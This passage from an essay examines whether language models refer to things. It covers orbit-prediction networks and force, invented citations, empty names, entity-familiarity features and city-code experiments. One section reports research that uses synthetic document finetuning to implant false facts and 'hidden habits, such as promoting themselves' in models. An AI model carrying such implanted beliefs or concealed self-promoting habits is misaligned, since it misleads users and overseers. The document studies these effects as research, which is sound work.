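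They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. Another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions, so it was capable of finding the law.

These results don't show that the network believed a false law of gravity. The five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, yet they produced different formulas. If the predictions had followed a single false law, each sample should have produced roughly the same formula, as the oracle's did. Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation is that its errors followed no short formula, and that the search, which always returns a formula, fitted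 chance features of each sample.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. Most answers were poor. These models had presumably read Newton's law many times, so the result suggests that they failed to recognise when to apply it, not that they lacked a concept of force.

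### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why force had not emerged in the orbit network and changed three things about its training.

They began with the tokens. Before training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered each bin's position from its token vector with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from the recovered positions looked like four fuzzy clouds. A network without accurate positions can't calculate the distances that force depends on. But this network's later layers may have contained a better map, since it could hardly have predicted orbits so accurately without one.

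In small experiments on one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's quality approximately followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33),

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained part by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for this. Fewer bins therefore give a better map, though if they are too wide the predictions become coarse. Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

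That let small errors build up when the network predicted a long stretch of an orbit from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved this by teaching the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the version with tokens, regardless of how much training data was used.

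Force still didn't emerge fully until the third change, which limited how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well linear probes recovered force and the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because, for a short time step Δ*t*,

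next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network with only two positions has to calculate the bend, while one with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The second network predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise, but its record of force was less precise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one with the worse record of force.

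The high score for force warrants caution for several reasons. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to learn how force changes with the star's mass. The equation above also implies that acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe could therefore recover the horizontal and vertical parts of the force from a network that encoded only those three positions.

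Li and colleagues warn about this kind of result in their 2025 paper on world models. They call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function could recover it from the network's output. They also point out that a short window of past observations often completely describes a physical system, so finding such a description inside a network may be no great achievement. The probe's success with the size of the force is better evidence, because size isn't a weighted sum of positions. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they didn't show that the network uses force to predict where the planet will go.

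### Forces that fine-tuning may erase

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test instead of the original training. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's parameters fixed and trained a linear probe to predict force from its activations. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe given only the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

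They also compared the network's activations before and after fine-tuning. Information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star had declined, while information about mass had not. A network without information about distance can't apply an inverse square law, even if it could before fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues attribute the decline to narrow fine-tuning data, because every star in their copy had the same mass. This seems a better explanation for the test on our solar system, which has only one star, than for the larger test, in which Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of different masses.

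Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had learned before the test. In a simulation of exploding stars, which none of the networks had learned to predict well, probes on the fixed activations recovered almost no information about the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the network learned about energy during the test.

The two 2026 papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues considered only a partial success. The probe's predictions were also wrong by about 25% on average. Internò and colleagues recovered a formula from these predictions that contained 1/*r*², but it added a second term where Newton's law multiplies by the masses. The original network probably contained a fair amount of information about force,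 but not a precise record of it.

### Telling a missing concept from a false law

A network that fails to predict forces may have no concept of force, may have one but attach a false law to it, or may have one that the test missed. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by looking for a state that represents force in the original network and then changing any they find.

| Interpretation | Probe on the original network | Changing the state it finds |
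|---|---|---|
| No concept of force | Fails, or succeeds by combining other quantities | The predicted path doesn't bend as a change in force would require |
| A concept with a false law | Finds a state that varies with force | The path bends, but the amounts follow the same wrong law in new cases |
| A concept the test missed | Finds a state that varies with force | The path bends by the right amount |

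In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the acceleration is 1/*r*² and the time step is 0.2. At a distance of 2, the acceleration is 0.25, so a planet's next position should be about 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 closer to the star than a straight line would put it. At a distance of 1, the difference is 0.04. Researchers could take a planet at distance 2 and set the candidate state to the value it normally has at distance 1. If the network uses that state as a record of force, the predicted path should bend about four times as much. If the network is continuing an ellipse, the bend should stay roughly the same, and changing the state for the ellipse's width should have a larger effect.

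The same experiment could reveal a false law. Under an inverse cube law, doubling the distance reduces the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. Finding a state whose value fell to an eighth would not be enough, because later layers might convert that value into the correct bend. The bend itself would have to be wrong. The predicted orbits would then be wrong too, unless another part of the network made up for the error. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly, so it is unlikely to have relied on a badly false law of force for those predictions. Such a law could exist only in states that the network used for something else.

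It is harder to tell whether this network has no concept of force or has one that the test missed. The probe results suggest that it has some record of force, but nobody in these studies changed that record and checked whether the predicted orbits changed. Researchers could also give the network an orbit in which something knocks the planet off course partway through. A network that relies on force should recover within a couple of steps, because it needs only the latest positions. One that fits an ellipse to the whole history should make errors for longer, since no single ellipse fits the path both before and after the knock.

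Even a successful intervention would not fully settle whether the state was about force. Priestley had a vessel of gas in front of him, which helps to explain how his word could refer to oxygen despite his false theory. Nobody can give a network a sample of force like that, so whether its state refers to force depends more on what the state does. A state that bends the predicted path towards the star for planets, comets and moons would be a good candidate, even if its values were somewhat wrong.

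### Whether the states are about planets

A network can predict orbits without its states being about planets. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a table, and it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A network that predicts unfamiliar orbits must do more than look up answers, and it almost certainly tracks positions. But these could be the positions of anything that moves in the same way. An electron attracted by a positive charge also obeys an inverse square law, and with suitable units its path could produce exactly the same numbers.

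The source of the training data might settle what the network's states are about, just as the local liquid settles what "water" refers to on Earth and Twin Earth. That source was a computer simulation. Vafa and colleagues chose its orbits to resemble those of known planets, but no planet's movements produced the data directly. On a causal theory, the states therefore seem to be about simulated planets, or perhaps, through the researchers' choices, about planets in general. They aren't about Mars, even if the network would predict its orbit well.

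The case for reference would be much stronger for a network trained on telescope records of Mars. Its states could be about Mars even if it predicted the planet's position by fitting ellipses and had no concept of force. Kepler was in much the same situation, and he was certainly thinking about Mars.

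## Names and concepts with nothing to refer to

A model can be wrong about Peano because he existed. When a model's words seem to be about something that never existed, it is harder to say what the model has got wrong.

People use the word "hallucination" both for false claims about real things and for names that refer to nothing. A chatbot asked for reading on names might say that Kripke defends the description theory in *Naming and Necessity*, which is a false claim about a real book. Or it might recommend Kripke's article "The Second Baptism of Names", which I made up for this example. You could correct the claim about the book by reading it, but you couldn't correct a claim about the article that way because the article doesn't exist.

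An invented citation refers to nothing, and it usually comes with a false belief that the article exists. No summary of the article could be accurate, whereas a model that is wrong about what a real book argues still refers to the book and may be right about other things in it. Even a program with no beliefs could produce an invented citation, by joining names and titles at random.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title or year. The boundary isn't always sharp. If a model cites "Kripke, *Naming and Reference*, 1970", the title is wrong, but most librarians would still be able to identify the work. On the description theory, the citation refers to the work that fits enough of the details, and on a causal theory, it refers to the work that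 the details came from. Here that is *Naming and Necessity* on both theories.

Many invented citations are harder to interpret as referring to a particular work because their parts come from different places. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to fictitious titles. In such cases the author's name refers to a real person, but the citation as a whole refers to nothing. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), ChatGPT once gave five medical references with nonexistent titles and catalogue numbers that referred to real but unrelated papers.

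Newer models still invent references, even when they can search the web. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against databases of published work. Some references had always failed to match, for example because of formatting problems, so the researchers counted only the increase since chatbots became common. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December. They looked only for titles that don't exist, so their figure estimates failed reference and excludes other citation errors, such as a wrong year for a real paper.

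*GhostCite* (2026) attributes fabricated citations partly to their rigid format, which a model can easily imitate. A plausible author, title and journal may be a good prediction of what a reference list would contain, even if no paper matches them.

### "Pegasus" and "phlogiston"

Philosophers call a name without a referent an empty name. If the meaning of a name were just the thing it refers to, "Pegasus" would have no meaning. But we understand the sentence "Pegasus has two wings", and "Pegasus does not exist" seems both meaningful and true.

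Frege held that a name has a sense, roughly a way of presenting something, as well as a referent, so "Pegasus" can have a sense without a referent. Russell treated such names as disguised descriptions. If "Pegasus" means "the winged horse of Bellerophon", then "Pegasus does not exist" means that nothing fits that description, which is true. This works well for "Pegasus", but it has the same problems as the description theory with names like "Gödel".

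Empty names are harder to explain for philosophers who think that a name contributes only its referent to the meaning of a sentence. Some accept that an empty name strictly has no meaning. Keith Donnellan proposed that "Pegasus does not exist" is true because the history of the name doesn't lead back to any individual. Alexius Meinong held that there are things that don't exist, and that Pegasus is one of them. Others say that authors create fictional characters, so "Sherlock Holmes" refers to a character, though not to an actual detective.

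"Phlogiston" is empty because the chemists who introduced it wrongly believed there was such a substance, not because it comes from a story. "Vulcan" is empty for the same kind of reason. After correctly predicting Neptune, Le Verrier tried to explain Mercury's orbit with a planet inside it, but there was no such planet. On a description theory, "phlogiston" is meaningful because we understand what a substance would have to do to be phlogiston, although nothing does it. On a causal theory, we can trace the word back to the chemists who introduced it, but not to a substance they named.

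If a language model inherits its words' referents from people, it can also inherit words that refer to nothing. Its word "phlogiston" would refer to nothing because the chemists' word referred to nothing. An invented article title has neither an article to refer to nor a history of use. By contrast, when a chatbot names a new poem "Tamsel", the name refers to the poem.

These theories also disagree about whether a claim about the invented article is false. Russell would say that "Kripke's article 'The Second Baptism of Names' defends Frege" is false, because there is no such article. Frege would say that it is neither true nor false. The difference matters little to a fact-checker, since on either view the claim isn't true, and changing its description of the article's argument won't make it true.

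### How models mark familiar names

A model might invent fewer facts if it could recognise names it has learned nothing about. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found evidence that a model's activations indicate which names these are. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sentences to complete about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They called something "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

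Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in a language model that were active mainly at the end of known names, or mainly at the end of unknown ones. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline nearly every question about unknown things. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about a nonexistent basketball player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

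This suggests how a misfire could lead the model to invent details. A name might look familiar, perhaps because it combines a common first name with a common surname, and activate the "known" feature even though the model has learned no facts about that person. The model would then answer instead of declining. Asked which team the person joined, it would probably name a team, because the question calls for one.

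The features separate things the model can recall facts about from things it can't, not real things from nonexistent ones. The researchers took the film names from Wikidata, a public database, so the "unknown" films were mostly real films that the model couldn't describe. The same misfire could lead the model to invent a director for an obscure real film or for a film that doesn't exist. The first would be a false claim about a real film, while the second wouldn't be about any film.

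More recent work raises doubts about how much these features do when nobody is interfering with them. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment with the "unknown" feature. Strengthening it raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%, but pushed the feature far beyond any value it had on ordinary text. Setting it to a high but natural value at the end of the name raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A value as extreme as the original experiment's, set at the same place, raised it by 12 points.

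Another test of the "known" feature used pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name, and the feature's value was also higher. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this advantage, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it. Since both names have the same referent, the feature seems to track how familiar a name is, not what it refers to. It also doesn't seem to give the model access to the facts.

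One of Che and Li's tests nearly imitates a misfire. They gave unknown names the internal values of known names and measured how much this increased Gemma's tendency to answer. Gemma normally declined questions about unknown things 28 points more often than questions about known ones. Changing the "known" feature removed about 20% of this gap and changing the "unknown" feature removed about 7%, but neither effect was clearly different from zero.

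They then tried a broader direction, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. Making unknown names look known along this direction removed 61% of the gap in Gemma, or about 17 points, but only 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The reverse change, making known names look unknown, reproduced 89% of Llama's gap. A misfire therefore looks like a good explanation for some of Gemma's invented answers, but a less convincing one for Llama's. Llama's later layers might compensate for a wrong value, as Che and Li suggest, or the model might have other signs that a name is unfamiliar.

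### Asking whether something is real

Familiarity features don't show whether a model takes something to exist. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They gave the model questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where tavoxidine is something they made up, and compared how likely it was to continue with "real" and with "fictional".

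Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a smaller version of the test. For each thing *e*, they computed

*p*(*e*) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

and averaged the result over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, which are the general instructions a model receives before a conversation. If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.06 and "fictional" a probability of 0.54, for example, *p*(*e*) is 0.1. They then subtracted the average for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real ones. A model that separates them perfectly scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0.

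They did this with a set of famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts and the Tyrell Corporation, and a set of newly invented ones, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. They paired each with a real thing of the same type, such as orrenite with olivine and the Ondari with the Irrawaddy.

The researchers were checking for side effects of synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents written as if a false claim were true. They compared the original Qwen3-8B with 25 copies, each trained on a single false claim. They also tested a model trained on documents about many claims, with each document's claim in the prompt, so that it would believe any claim given in a prompt.

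| Fictional things | Model | Average for real things | Average for fictional things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | Trained on one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Famous fiction | Trained to believe facts in prompts | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| New inventions | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| New inventions | Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
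| New inventions | Trained to believe facts in prompts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on one false fact made the models much more likely to call newly made-up things real, even though the training documents weren't about those things. It did not make the models doubt that real things were real. On average, they still leaned towards calling the made-up things fictional, but with far less confidence than before.

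Sutradhar and Roger say that subtracting the averages cancels out any general preference for the word "real". The subtraction can't cancel it completely, because the averages for real things were already close to 1 and had little room to rise. Some of the change could therefore be a new habit of answering "real". But such a habit wouldn't explain why the average for the real things matched with famous fiction went down slightly.

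Nutter and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on about 150 things using seven wordings, and found the same kind of damage. Training it on false facts reduced the difference between its ratings of real and made-up things from 87 to 67 points out of 100. The difference fell to 31 in models trained on documents that gave them hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. Those models gave the Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%.

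The damage doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of false beliefs. Nutter and colleagues also trained the false facts into a version of the model from before its chatbot training, then added the resulting parameter changes to the finished chatbot. The chatbot then believed the false facts somewhat less strongly, but the difference between real and made-up things was still 80 points. In a separate experiment on one of the hidden habits, they trained the earlier version on the documents and then trained it as a chatbot. It came to treat the invented things in its documents as real, but its average for other made-up things was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's.

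### Believing in a thing and referring to it

The real-or-fictional test measures the model's stated belief about whether something exists. To find out whether the model relies on this belief, you could ask it to plan a boat trip down the Ondari River and check whether its reply points out that the river doesn't exist.

Even the belief a model states depends on the wording of the prompt. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen wordings and kept seven, partly because some of the others barely separated real things from fictional ones. The opening "In truth, Hogwarts is", for example, would be a poor test. They also trained linear probes to look for the belief inside the model. According to the probes, the trained models separated real and made-up things less well mainly because they had become less sure of the real ones. Both methods showed that the separation weakened, but their results conflict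 on which beliefs changed.

The choice between "real" and "fictional" also doesn't suit mistakes like phlogiston, which was never part of a fiction. A model that can accurately describe the history of chemistry might reasonably give a third answer, but the test ignores all words except those two. A score near 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that neither word fits.

However it is worded, the test can't show whether a term has a referent, because that depends on more than what the model believes. Someone who thinks Troy was only a legend can still refer to Troy. Le Verrier was confident that Vulcan existed, but there was no such planet for him to refer to. Nutter and colleagues had to search the web for each of their invented names to check that it wasn't already in use. A search could still miss a small stream that local people call the Ondari. But if the researchers invented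 the name independently, the match alone wouldn't make the model's word refer to that stream.

The training documents for the hidden habits described invented companies and people. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave them, on average, a 25% chance of being real, and afterwards it gave them 95%. Training made the model almost certain that they existed, but their names still referred to no real company or person. If authors create the characters they write about, these names might refer to characters in the researchers' documents, and the model's belief that those characters were real companies and people would then be false.

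## Scoring reference and accuracy separately

An ordinary factual test marks a model's answers right or wrong, so a false answer about the right thing gets the same mark as an answer about something else. One way to start separating these two cases is to measure how closely the model's answers track the thing asked about, as well as their error.

Suppose five lakes are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres deep. Asked about them in that order, a model gives depths of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 metres. Every answer is false, but each extra metre of depth adds exactly a metre to the answer. If *aᵢ* is the model's answer for a lake and *dᵢ* is the lake's true depth, the correlation between them is

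*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*dᵢ* − *d̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)²),

where *ā* and *d̄* are the averages. This is the tracking score. The error score is the average distance from the truth,

*E* = Σ|*aᵢ* − *dᵢ*| / *n*,

where *n* is the number of lakes. The answers differ from their average of 80 by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the depths differ from their average of 30 by the same amounts. That makes *r* equal to 1000/1000, or 1, while *E* is 50 metres.

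Suppose the lakes' surface areas, in the same order, are 20, 50, 10, 40 and 30 square kilometres. These differ from their average by −10, 20, −20, 10 and 0, so their correlation with the answers is 100/1000, or 0.1. The answers correlate much more strongly with depth than with area. If we had found the five answers as unlabelled numbers inside the model, this would be a good reason to think they were related to depth.

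The two scores can disagree in several ways, as other sets of answers about the same lakes show.

| Answers, in metres | Tracking score | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 31, 29, 30, 29, 31 | 0 | 12 |
| 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 | 24 |
| 50, 20, 30, 40, 10 | −0.6 | 16 |

The answers in the second row have the smallest error, but they don't show which lake is deeper. A model could produce them by knowing roughly how deep lakes usually are. The answers in the first row are much further from the truth, yet you could correct all of them by subtracting 50.

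### What the tracking score leaves open

The third row's score of −1 is as informative as a score of 1, because you could recover every depth by subtracting the answer from 60. The model might have the depths backwards. But if the surfaces of all five lakes are 60 metres above sea level, their beds are at 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 metres, and the answers would all be true as answers about the height of the lake bed.

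Choosing the referent that gives the smallest error would repeat the description theory, with numbers in place of beliefs. We would have to say that the answers were about bed height, and so count a model that was wrong about depth as right about a quantity we hadn't asked for. It is better to test the model on a lake where the two interpretations predict different answers. Suppose a sixth lake is 20 metres deep and its surface is 200 metres above sea level, so its bed is at 180 metres. A model that has depth backwards should answer 40, and one that reports bed height should answer 180.

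As with probes, this only works for alternatives that researchers have thought of. It also wouldn't distinguish a model with false beliefs about lakes from one with true beliefs about guidebooks that exaggerate every lake's depth by 50 metres.

In the fourth row, the model is right about three lakes but swaps the depths of the first and the last. It may have false beliefs about both lakes, or it may have mixed up their names. We can't tell which from the depths alone, so we would have to ask about something else, such as which country each lake is in.

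A high score can also happen by chance when there are so few lakes. Five unrelated numbers have a 1 in 120 chance of being in the same order as the depths. If researchers compared the model's answers with 50 unrelated quantities, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one had the same order as the answers. So they should choose the quantities in advance or check the best match on new lakes.

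Tracking is therefore not enough for reference, because a state can track one thing while being about another. On causal views it isn't necessary either, since Luke refers to Peano without tracking anything about him. If Luke had read one article about each lake, and the writers had made up the depths, his answers about the depths might have a tracking score of zero, but they would still be false answers about those lakes.

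Internal states can also be about something without tracking it at the time. Baker and colleagues mention cells in a mouse's brain that normally respond to the mouse's location in a maze. Neuroscientists sometimes interpret these cells as representing routes the mouse has never taken. The mouse is not on those routes at the time, so the cells cannot be tracking its location on them.

### A city known by its distances

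The model in the lake example already had names for the lakes, but Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave models a new name for a city and trained them on little more than its distances from other places. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions and answers about codes such as "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. The code stood for Paris, but no training document stated this. Four other codes stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

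After this training, the researchers asked the model which city each code stood for, and it answered correctly 56% of the time on average. When they asked it to choose a common food in the city from five options, it gave the right answer a 57% probability. The wrong options came from nearby countries. The training questions hadn't mentioned food, so the model must have connected the code with what it already knew about the city or its country.

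The experiment gave the model more help than distances alone. The training data also included compass directions, such as the fact that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. Every prompt began with an explanation that a company had given codes to cities around the world, so the model didn't have to work out that the codes stood for real cities. But the researchers paired each code only with known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't simply name a close neighbour.

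A model might also answer "Paris" because Paris is famous. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about the other codes. It named the right city much more often than this baseline. But fame still affected the answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 named Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to cities within Turkey.

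Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, calls this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning, because the steps that lead to the conclusion don't appear in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without written reasoning, and it did no better than the baseline. This suggests that during training the fine-tuned model had already inferred which city the code stood for, instead of recalling distances and inferring the city when asked.

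The 56% is mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and the best current ones are far more capable. GPT-4 already did better in the original study. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) attempted the most direct later replication in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, using Google's Gemma 3 12B, and succeeded only in part. When they trained small additions to every layer, the model almost never answered the new questions about the city. Training an addition to one middle layer had some success, perhaps because the model had less room to memorise the training examples.

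Wang and colleagues got the same effect with an even smaller change. They trained a single vector and added it to the activation only where the code appeared. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the city, which it uses for many purposes, and that training steers the code's activation towards that representation. If so, the model has attached a new name to a concept it already had rather than building a new one from distances, which would explain how it can answer questions about food.

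The vectors that training produced were usually quite unlike the difference between the activation for the real name and the activation for the code, which would be the obvious vector to add. In a version of the experiment where codes stood for arithmetic functions, training again from a different random start also produced a different vector. So different internal changes can make a model treat a code as standing for the same thing, and researchers can't reliably tell what a code stands for by checking whether its vector resembles that of a familiar name.

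Asking the model which city a code stands for tests whether it can identify the referent, not whether the code has one. Treutlein and colleagues used "City 50337" for Paris when they generated their data. On a causal theory, that code therefore refers to Paris even when the model names another city.

### What false distances would add

The distances in this experiment were already slightly wrong, because before training the researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometres in either direction and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. The model could still name the city because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of examples. Errors that were all in the same direction would be a more interesting test of reference.

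The effect of such errors depends on where the known cities are. A town on a straight road might have one known city 3,000 kilometres to the west and another 3,000 kilometres to the east. If the training data put both at 3,500 kilometres, both distances are false, but the town's real position is still the best fit. If the known cities are instead both to the west, at 3,000 and 4,000 kilometres, and the data put them at 3,500 and 4,500, the distances are false for the town but exactly right for a place 500 kilometres further east.

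Researchers could build both cases with real cities. In the first, they would exaggerate every distance to Paris and check by calculation that Paris still fits the distances better than any other large city. If the model then names Paris and suggests French food while repeating the exaggerated distances, it has identified the right city even though its beliefs about the distances are all false. This result would be compatible with any theory of reference, because Paris is still the best fit for the false distances.

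The second case would separate the theories. Suppose some training documents state that City 50337 is the company's code for Paris, but all the distances are those of Berlin. The researchers could then ask about the city's language, food and river, none of which the documents mention, and record two scores:

- the identification score, which is the share of these answers that suit Paris;
- the mean error of the distances the model gives for the code, measured from Paris.

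A high identification score with a large error would mean that the model had kept the code attached to Paris and learned false distances. If the answers fit Berlin, the distances would have outweighed the statement about the code. The researchers should also run the experiment in reverse, with a code for Berlin and distances from Paris, so that a preference for the more famous city can't produce a high score in both.

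They could also vary the number of documents that name the city. If one document in a thousand is enough for the model to keep treating the code as a name for Paris, it treats a statement about what a name stands for quite differently from an ordinary fact about the place. If the naming documents have to outnumber the ones that give distances, its behavior is closer to what the weighted description theory predicts. Either result would show how the model identifies a referent, but a causal theorist could still say that the code refers to Paris in both cases, because that is how the company used it.

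### Four tests of whether a model keeps hold of the same thing

Rhee points out that we can't look inside other people to see who or what they are referring to, so we judge by whether they can tell cases apart, accept corrections and return to the same topic later. Similar tests are possible for models. The table lists four suggested tests, using the example of a model that has a false belief about the depth of Lake Geneva. There are no results yet for the set as a whole.

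| Test | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another name | Train the model on a false depth for "Lake Geneva" in English, then ask in French about "le Léman" | Share of answers that repeat the false depth, minus the share that give it for a different lake |
| Nearest neighbours | Ask which of five similar lakes fits a set of clues that don't involve depth | (Share correct − 0.2) / 0.8, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result |
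| New evidence | Supply a survey that corrects the depth, then ask some questions that depend on depth and some that don't | Share of dependent answers that change as they should, minus the share of other answers that change |
| An internal change | Change the state that seems to record the lake's depth while the model does several tasks that need it | Share of correct changes on the worst task, minus the share of answers about other lakes that change |

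The first test uses a falsehood because a shared mistake is better evidence than a shared truth. A model that gives the right depth under both names may have learned each from a separate text, whereas if it gives the same unusual wrong depth under both after training in English only, the names are probably connected inside the model. If it repeats the false depth in 80% of its French answers but also gives that depth in 15% of its answers about Lake Constance, the score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

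Similar spelling could produce a high score by itself, so "Léman" is a better choice than the German "Genfersee". The form of the question matters too. Treutlein and colleagues cite earlier work on the "reversal curse", which found that models trained on a relationship in one order often can't use it in the other. A model that learned the lake's depth might be unable to say which lake has that depth, whatever the lake is called.

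A low score also doesn't prove that the two names refer to different things. Someone can use "the morning star" and "the evening star" for years without realising that both are Venus. The test measures whether the model treats two names as names for the same thing.

The main difficulty with the neighbour test is deciding which incorrect answers to offer. Treutlein and colleagues first offered the right country alongside the countries closest to it. This was too easy even for a model with no special training, because models tended to pick the country in the middle of the others. When the answer was France, they instead listed countries around Belgium, so that France was not in the middle. They also used all 120 orders of the five options so that a preference for a particular letter would not affect the result. A test with lakes would need the same precautions, and all the lakes should be about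 equally famous.

A low score on this test doesn't show that the model's word fails to refer. Luke would fail it with "Peano" and "Gödel", and Putnam would fail it with "elm" and "beech", yet their words still refer.

In the third test, the model may accept the survey only to agree with the user. The questions that depend on depth help detect this. A model that repeats the new depth but still recommends an anchor chain of the old length has revised little beyond the stated depth. Suppose 18 of 20 answers that depend on depth change correctly, and 3 of 20 that don't depend on it also change. The score is 0.9 − 0.15, or 0.75. Researchers could repeat the test with a child's guess in place of the survey. If the model accepts the guess just as readily, its revisions are poor evidence that it weighs evidence about the lake, although they may still show which lake it takes the conversation to be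 about.

### When a change reaches only one task

The fourth test is the most demanding, because a model may not have a single state that all its answers about a thing rely on. For example, the pressure at the bottom of a lake, the length of anchor chain a boat needs there and the volume of water all depend on the lake's depth, so changing the model's state for depth should change all three answers. The score uses the worst task because a high average could hide a task that the state doesn't affect.

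Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, shows how this can go wrong when a model is changed by training instead of by directly changing its activations. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,075 real cities, identified only by codes. The models never received coordinates. They were trained on the answers to seven kinds of geometrical question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle between three, or whether two lines between cities cross. A model trained on all seven developed an internal map that looked much like a map of the world.

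Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on one kind of question about them at a time. After learning the cities through questions about angles, the model could also use them in the other kinds of question, but after learning them through distances, it could use them only for distances. The distance questions gave the model enough information to place the new cities on its map, but it didn't place them there.

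Adding distances to other training even did harm. We might expect training on two kinds of question, *j* and *k*, to help with a third kind, *i*, as much as the better of the two does alone:

Imp*ᵢ*(*j* and *k*) = max(Imp*ᵢ*(*j*), Imp*ᵢ*(*k*)),

where Imp is the improvement. Pairs that included distance fell below this level, and only they did so consistently. Park also trained a linear probe to recover coordinates from the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the new training included distances. The location in the ocean wasn't to blame, because a model that learned Atlantis from the start placed it as well as any other city.

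This seems to conflict with the experiment on City 50337, where a model trained largely on distances could then discuss food. But GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris and needed only to connect the code to it, whereas Park's model had no earlier concept of an Atlantis city. GPT-3.5's training also included compass directions, and the models differ enormously in size, so the two experiments don't show which difference explains the results. Park doesn't know why distance behaves differently from the other tasks, and it may not behave differently in large language models.

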